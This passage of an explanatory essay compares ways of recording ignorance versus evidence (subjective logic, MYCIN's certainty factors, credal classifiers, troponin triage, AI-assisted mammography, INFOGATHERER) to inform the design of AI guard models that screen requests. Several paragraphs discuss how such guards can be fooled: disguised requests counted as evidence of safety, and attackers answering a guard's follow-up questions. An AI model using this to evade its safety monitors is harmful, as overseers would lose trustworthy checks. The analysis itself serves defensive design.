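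Their example is a claim about software that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a prior weight of 2, that gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add more uncertainty by hand because the test data might not be representative, and the counts can't show whether it is.

In a driving simulator, a monitor examines video frames in batches of ten. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A batch without violations gives a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, in the claim that the detector is meeting its target, and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method first adds the batch's evidence to the existing evidence for the claim. If the batch contained violations, the method then moves part of the belief in the claim directly to disbelief.

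This second step deliberately departs from Bayesian updating. If the method only added counts, nine good frames and one violation would barely change the belief based on the test results alone. If the second step instead moves a share of belief equal to the monitor's disbelief (1/12 here), the belief drops from 0.956 to about 0.88. The larger drop makes sense if one violation may mean that conditions have changed, for example because of fog or an unfamiliar type of cone.

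The penalties could add up, however. Suppose one frame in a hundred is a violation, and one in every ten groups of ten frames contains a violation. As evidence accumulates, each clean group counts for less, while each violation still removes a twelfth of the belief. On this reading of the rule, the belief would fall below 0.2 after 500 groups, although 99% of the frames were fine. It would then work as an alarm but not as an estimate of how often the detector succeeds. Herd and colleagues suggest making old evidence fade when no fresh evidence arrives. Making it fade all the time would reduce the problem, because clean groups would keep more of their influence.

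The monitor also has a flaw that bears directly on request B. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so ten frames of empty road give a belief of 0.83 that the cone detector is working, although it had nothing to detect. Subjective logic can represent this ignorance as uncertainty, but the monitor records it as evidence of safety before applying the formulas. Skipping such frames would fix the problem.

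Herd and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where every cone's position is known. Outside simulation, someone would have to check a sample to estimate how many cones a vehicle had missed, just as they would to estimate how many harmful requests a guard model had passed. The method also treats each group of frames as independent evidence, though consecutive groups may show the same cones from almost the same angle.

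### From sensors to text

A mapping program can identify the cells it has not observed, because geometry determines where each beam went. If the robot returns to a cell, the program can add the new reading to the earlier ones. A guard model has no grid of cells, so someone has to decide which past requests are similar enough to request B to count as evidence about it.

Bauer and colleagues use a neural network to predict whether cells are occupied, then check its predictions with a conventional sensor model. The mass remaining on "unknown" indicates whether a cell contains only the network's prediction or also a verified reading. The same approach might work for a guard, which could leave most of its mass on "unknown" for a new kind of request until reviewers had examined some examples. A language model's prediction about the request, however fluent, would then count for less than a reviewer's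 verdict.

Sensors also have errors that engineers can study in advance. Murphy explains that an engineer can derive a sensor model from tests, physics or experience. In one example, a sonar with a range of 10 feet reports an obstacle 6 feet away. For a cell 3.5 feet away in the centre of the beam, the model's formula averages a score for closeness (0.65) and one for being central (1), which gives a probability of 0.83 that the cell is empty. The formula is crude, but it is easy to improve by checking sonar readings against distances measured in a room.

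A good error model can matter more than whether a system uses one number or two. *2D sonar occupancy grid* (Moravec, 1998) describes a robot that took 624 sonar readings in a hallway with mirrorlike walls. More than half of the distances were too long or missing, yet the robot produced a good map because a learning process had adjusted its sensor model to that kind of hallway. Carvalho and Ventura (2013) compared three sonar mapping methods and found that, after a filter removed bad readings, all three improved and performed about equally well. A guard's operator can build such an error model only for familiar kinds of request.

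Independence is also easier to arrange with sensors. Ivanjko and colleagues generally used a new reading only after the robot had moved by more than the diagonal of a cell. This method can't separate the errors of two guard models trained on the same examples.

The largest difference is that guard models face people who choose the input to mislead them. Identifying military targets is a closer parallel than mapping a corridor, because an enemy can use disguises and decoys. A smooth wall can also mislead a sonar by deflecting the beam, so that the space in front of the wall and beyond it seems empty. The reading is then recorded as evidence of free space rather than as ignorance, much as a guard model might count a well-disguised request as evidence of safety. But the robot can take another reading from a different angle, and the wall won't change in response, whereas a guard model that asks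 a question gets its answer from the attacker.

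## The record in medical diagnosis and triage

Medicine is a favourable setting for systems that distinguish an unproven diagnosis from one that has been ruled out, because patients, unlike attackers, usually want the right answer, and a doctor who is unsure can often order another test. Developers have built such systems since the 1970s, some with special methods for representing ignorance and others with ordinary thresholds.

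### Belief and disbelief in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It used several hundred if-then rules from infectious disease specialists. Most rules had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which showed how strongly the premises supported or opposed the conclusion.

For each hypothesis, the original program stored a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD). Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, relates both to ordinary probability. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$, his equations amount to

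$$\text{MB} = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}, \qquad \text{MD} = \frac{P(h) - P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}$$

MB applies to evidence in favour and MD to evidence against. If a test raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.8, MB is the increase of 0.6 divided by the initial 0.8 probability of no infection, which is 0.75. The MBs of two supporting rules combine into MB₁ + MB₂ − MB₁MB₂, the same formula Dempster's rule gives for two detectors that agree.

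The program then subtracted one measure from the other to get a single certainty factor:

$$\text{CF} = \text{MB} - \text{MD}$$

In MYCIN, a hypothesis with no evidence scored 0 (0 − 0), and so did one with equally strong evidence for and against it (0.9 − 0.9, for example). Many of the program's rules treated any certainty factor of 0.2 or less as "not known", so MYCIN handled conflict and ignorance the same way. Its developers came to regard this as a weakness.

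They replaced the formula for a different reason, which they explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Eight or nine rules supporting a hypothesis could bring its MB to 0.999. If a single opposing rule then contributed an MD of 0.8, the factor fell to 0.199, just below the cutoff, and the program discarded a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence favoured. From about 1977, MYCIN used

$$\text{CF} = \frac{\text{MB} - \text{MD}}{1 - \min(\text{MB}, \text{MD})}$$

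which gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. The new version also saved computing, because the program no longer had to store both measures. It kept one running factor per hypothesis and updated that as evidence arrived.

MYCIN thus lost its second channel partly to save memory. Fixing the first problem didn't require removing that channel. Dempster's rule, applied to the same 0.999 and 0.8, gives a belief of 0.995, a disbelief of 0.004 and an uncommitted mass of 0.001. For 0.9 in favor and 0.9 against, it gives a belief and a disbelief of 0.47 each, with 0.05 uncommitted, while the new certainty factor is still 0.

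According to MYCIN's developers, a certainty factor of 0.2 in a single rule could also mean two things: that the evidence raised the probability by a well-established 20%, or that the specialist suspected a link but was only 20% sure of it. Some factors also reflected how dangerous an organism was. *Pseudomonas* got a higher factor in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. One number therefore combined the balance of evidence, its weight and the harm a mistake could do, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

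### What the certainty factors assumed

MYCIN's designers intended certainty factors as an alternative to probability, but Adams showed that much of the method could be derived from probability theory by assuming independence. Two pieces of evidence had to be independent both among all patients and among patients with the disease. This severely restricts the values that can be assigned. If a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and one finding has an MB of 0.7, any other supporting finding must have an MB of no more than about 0.04, or the combined probability would exceed 1. The specialists who supplied the numbers did not know about this limit.

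Adams also found that certainty factors could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the factor measures how far the evidence moved the probability rather than the final probability.

In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, David Heckerman proved that the original definition was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine factors. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, describes a definition that does fit. It uses the likelihood ratio $\lambda$, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

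$$\text{CF} = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/\lambda & \lambda \ge 1 \\ \lambda - 1 & \lambda < 1 \end{cases}$$

Under Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. A factor of 0.999 corresponds to a ratio of 1,000, and a factor of −0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which converts back to 0.995, the same value the revised formula gives. MYCIN was therefore doing Bayesian updating in another notation when it combined evidence for one hypothesis.

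The proof also makes explicit that pieces of evidence must be independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. With more than two possible diseases, the second condition almost never holds. Fever and cough might be independent among patients with flu, and also among patients with a broken leg, but when the two groups are combined, a patient with a fever is much more likely to have a cough. A guard model that adds up evidence against "harmful" would have the same problem, because "safe" covers thousands of unrelated kinds of request.

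### The blinded test

Despite these faults, MYCIN gave good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. The prescriptions came from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing where each came from or that a program had produced some of them.

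The raters judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist received 50. A majority of raters approved MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases, while the specialists averaged 4.4. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism. A test on only ten patients can't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it is good evidence that the two were comparable.

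Yu and his co-workers also recorded how the patients' own doctors dealt with uncertainty. In eight cases the doctors prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of them one drug or none would have been enough. The doctors covered every treatable organism too, but with more side effects and a higher risk of further infection.

The certainty factors probably contributed little to MYCIN's result. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment didn't change in any case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in three. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the treatment was this stable because one drug often works against many organisms. Most conclusions also came from a single rule, so the program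 rarely had to combine factors.

This experiment varied the precision of the numbers and didn't compare one channel with two. But it suggests that MYCIN's strength came from its detailed rules and from choosing treatments that could cover several possible diagnoses at once. MYCIN's developers acknowledged that they would have had less reason to trust it if it had to name the single best diagnosis. A guard model that must allow or block a request has no equivalent of a drug that covers both possibilities, although a partial answer comes close.

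### Returning more than one diagnosis

A credal classifier, which works with sets of probabilities, can return several diagnoses when the evidence doesn't rule out all but one. Suppose a patient's results favour Alzheimer's disease over dementia with Lewy bodies by 3 to 1, but one test is missing. A cautious credal classifier calculates the odds for every result the missing test could have had. If the test could only double or halve the odds, they would end up at 6 to 1 or 1.5 to 1, so the classifier returns only Alzheimer's. If the test could multiply or divide the odds by 4, they could end up at 12 to 1 or 3 to 4, so it returns both diagnoses. A classifier that ignores the missing test gives Alzheimer's a 75% probability in both cases.

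*Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003), by Marco Zaffalon and colleagues, applied this approach to computerised tests of memory and attention. Many patients' results were incomplete. The classifier's predictions were up to 95% correct, and it also distinguished Alzheimer's from dementia with Lewy bodies effectively. The value of the 95% figure depends on how often the classifier commits to one diagnosis.

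It matters more that the credal classifier leaves the right cases open. In *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, Corani and Zaffalon (2008) compared a later version of this classifier with naive Bayes, its counterpart with exact probabilities, on a range of general datasets. Naive Bayes was considerably less accurate on the cases that the credal classifier left open than on the others, so the credal classifier was identifying cases in which a single answer was unreliable.

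Ordinary confidence scores can do this too. *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier* tested a system that gives one diagnosis with a measure of confidence. Its balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, was 82.3% over five groups of people and 93.6% on the half of patients for whom it was most confident. The two dementia studies used different patients and diagnoses, so they can't show which method is better, but a figure close to 95% doesn't require sets of probabilities.

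A doctor learns more from a set of possible diagnoses than from low confidence alone. If the set includes Alzheimer's and Lewy body dementia but not vascular dementia, the doctor can tell which test to order next. The doctor can also avoid some antipsychotic drugs until the diagnosis is clear, because people with Lewy body dementia can react severely to them. A guard with a dozen categories of harm could use such sets to choose a specialist reviewer. For a guard with only two labels, the only set with more than one label is "harmful or safe", which doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look.

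### Rule out, rule in, observe

Emergency departments successfully use a third answer, besides yes and no, without imprecise probabilities. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, so doctors who suspect a heart attack measure troponin when the patient arrives and again an hour later. The European Society of Cardiology publishes thresholds for the common tests. For one of them, a first reading below 12 nanograms per litre that changes by less than 3 rules out a heart attack. A first reading of at least 52, or a change of at least 5, rules one in, meaning the patient probably needs urgent treatment. Everyone else stays for observation and more tests.

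TRAPID-AMI, a study published in 2016, applied this rule to 1,282 patients:

| Zone | Patients | Share of all patients | Share with a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out | 813 | 63.4% | 0.9% |
| Observe | 285 | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Rule in | 184 | 14.4% | 77.2% |

The rule settled nearly four fifths of cases within about an hour. It wrongly ruled out 7 of the 213 heart attacks. Almost a quarter of the patients it ruled in had something other than a heart attack, but a false alarm there leads to further examination, not an irreversible decision.

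The observation zone works much like Chow's rule, which sends middling scores to review regardless of why they are middling. Many patients in the zone have long-standing heart or kidney disease that keeps their troponin moderately high. Doctors know such patients well, and the evidence about them is ambiguous rather than absent.

The rule handles a real absence of evidence by taking into account how long ago the pain began. Troponin takes time to rise, so a low reading soon after the pain begins is weak evidence that the heart is undamaged. The European guidelines allow doctors to rule out a heart attack from one very low reading only if the pain began more than three hours earlier. Otherwise they need a second sample. The rule's designers knew when the test was likely to miss a heart attack and set the thresholds accordingly. An operator can also account for a guard's known blind spots,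 for example by never accepting a low score for text that the guard can't decode, but can't do this for blind spots that nobody has found.

A randomised trial in Australia, RAPID-TnT, compared the one-hour rule with a three-hour rule in about 3,300 patients. Under the one-hour rule, emergency departments discharged 45% of patients, compared with 32% under the three-hour rule, and patients' stays there were about an hour shorter. In both groups, 1.0% of patients died or had a heart attack within 30 days.

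The results were less reassuring after a year, when 5.0% of the one-hour group and 3.8% of the other group had died or had a heart attack, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among patients whose first reading was low, the figures were 3.7% and 2.3%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that doctors investigated these patients less after a low reading, which is good evidence against a current heart attack but not evidence of healthy arteries.

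### AI systems that defer to clinicians

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, decides whether to accept an existing AI system's reading of a medical image or defer to a clinician. It uses past cases with known diagnoses to estimate, for each range of the AI's score, whether the AI or the clinician was right more often. For example, if the AI was right in 97% of cases with very low scores and clinicians in 95%, CoDoC accepts the AI's reading in that range. If the figures for middling scores were 60% and 80%, it defers to the clinician.

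On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. It used one AI score per image, so it can't defer to a clinician on an unfamiliar image that the AI scores confidently, unless such images were common enough in the past cases to affect its estimates.

Later studies tested similar ideas on women attending screening. PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women published in 2025, sorted mammograms into three zones. The AI marked those it scored as clearly normal, warned radiologists who were about to clear a highly suspicious one, and left the rest unmarked. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. But they could choose when to use the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

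The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and their reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group. The final results, published in January 2026, counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers.

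The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist also read every image, so there was still a chance to see an unfamiliar kind of tumour if the AI gave it a low score.

### Choosing the next question

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) is the most direct recent test of whether recording ignorance helps a system decide what to ask. Its system starts from an incomplete account of a medical or legal problem and asks questions until it can choose among several answers. A language model first reads relevant documents and assigns Dempster-Shafer mass to one answer, to a pair, or to the full set when a passage is too vague to favour any. The system then uses Yager's rule to combine the masses from different passages.

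Suppose the system assigns a patient with a cough a mass of 0.5 on flu, 0.3 on "flu or COVID" and 0.2 on "allergy, flu or COVID". To decide whether to stop, it divides each shared mass equally among the diagnoses that share it. That gives flu 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.07, or 0.72, which is below the required 0.85, so the system asks another question. If no diagnosis has reached 0.85 after 15 turns, the system abstains.

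To choose the question, it calculates how much each possible answer would reduce two quantities:

$$\text{nonspecificity} = \sum_A m(A)\log_2\bigl(2^{|A|}-1\bigr), \qquad \text{discord} = -\sum_A m(A)\log_2 m(A)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of diagnoses in the set $A$. Nonspecificity is 0 when all the mass is on single diagnoses, and about 1.04 for the patient with the cough. The system first asks the question with the largest expected reduction in nonspecificity, such as whether the patient has lost their sense of smell. Once nonspecificity is low, it chooses questions based on discord, which measures competition between the remaining candidates. Ignorance and conflict therefore lead to different questions, but the separation is imperfect because Yager's rule has already counted contradictions as ignorance.

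The researchers tested the system on 1,273 questions from medical exams and 211 from legal ones. They removed facts from each question and gave them to a second language model, which played the patient or client. The comparison included three earlier methods and a version of the same system that used exact probabilities in place of masses. These are the medical results, with the average number of turns in brackets:

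| Method | gpt-5-nano | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides when to ask | 41.6% (2.1) | 39.2% (1.8) |
| MediQ | 59.1% (10.7) | 56.4% (9.9) |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 63.8% (7.6) | 59.5% (8.3) |
| Same system, exact probabilities | 67.5% (8.3) | 64.2% (8.0) |
| Full system, with masses | 69.3% (7.4) | 68.1% (7.1) |

With gpt-5-nano, the full system beat the best earlier method by 5.5 percentage points, and the version with exact probabilities beat it by 3.7. With Qwen3, the leads were 8.6 and 4.7 points. The masses therefore added 1.8 points with gpt-5-nano and 3.9 with Qwen3. They also reduced the number of questions by about one per conversation. On the legal questions, they added 5.2 and 6.4 points.

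All four differences favour the version with masses, but none is large relative to the likely random variation. For two separate runs on 1,273 questions, chance alone typically produces a gap of nearly 2 points, and on 211 questions a gap of nearly 5. The version with exact probabilities was also at a disadvantage because it treated every possibility as equally likely when the documents gave no probability, which makes ignorance look like evidence for an even split. A Bayesian version with sensible base rates, or with a distribution over the probabilities, would have been a stronger comparison.

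The source of the evidence mattered at least as much as how it was represented. When gpt-5-nano wrote its own reference document instead of using passages from medical textbooks, the full system's success rate rose from 69.3% to 74.6%. The same change lowered the legal score from 66.5% to 64.1%.

Exam questions also differ from diagnosis. One of the medical examples asks for the normal pressures in the right ventricle, a fact no patient could supply. The simulated patients answered from a list of true facts, so the test doesn't cover people who misremember or lie.

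### What the next test contributed

The troponin rule and the screening programmes achieved their results without a separate measure of ignorance. *INFOGATHERER* gives the best estimate of how much such a measure adds when everything else stays the same, which is a few points at most. Medicine's success with third answers seems to have come mainly from having a useful next step. The formal methods helped more with choosing that step, by showing which diagnoses remained possible or which question would distinguish them.

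The two contributions also depend on each other. Suppose a better record of ignorance raises the share of sick patients sent for a further test from 80% to 90%. Doctors then find 9.5 more of every hundred sick patients if the test detects 95% of cases, but only 2 more if it detects 20%. A guard operator whose reviewers are overworked, or who can't check what users say, is in the same situation as doctors with the weaker test, and better reviewers would help more than a better measure of ignorance.

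A second troponin test is useful because the patient's blood has changed in the meantime, but running a guard model again on the same request produces no new evidence. The next step has to bring in something from outside the request, such as a specialist reviewer, a trial run of a proposed action in an isolated copy of the system, or a record of the user's earlier actions.

Doctors also learn about many of their mistakes. A patient sent home with a heart attack often comes back, and cancer registries record tumours that screening missed, which allowed the MASAI researchers to count them. The operator of a guard model rarely learns what someone did with an answer. If the guard wrongly allows request B, the request will probably stay in the records as harmless.
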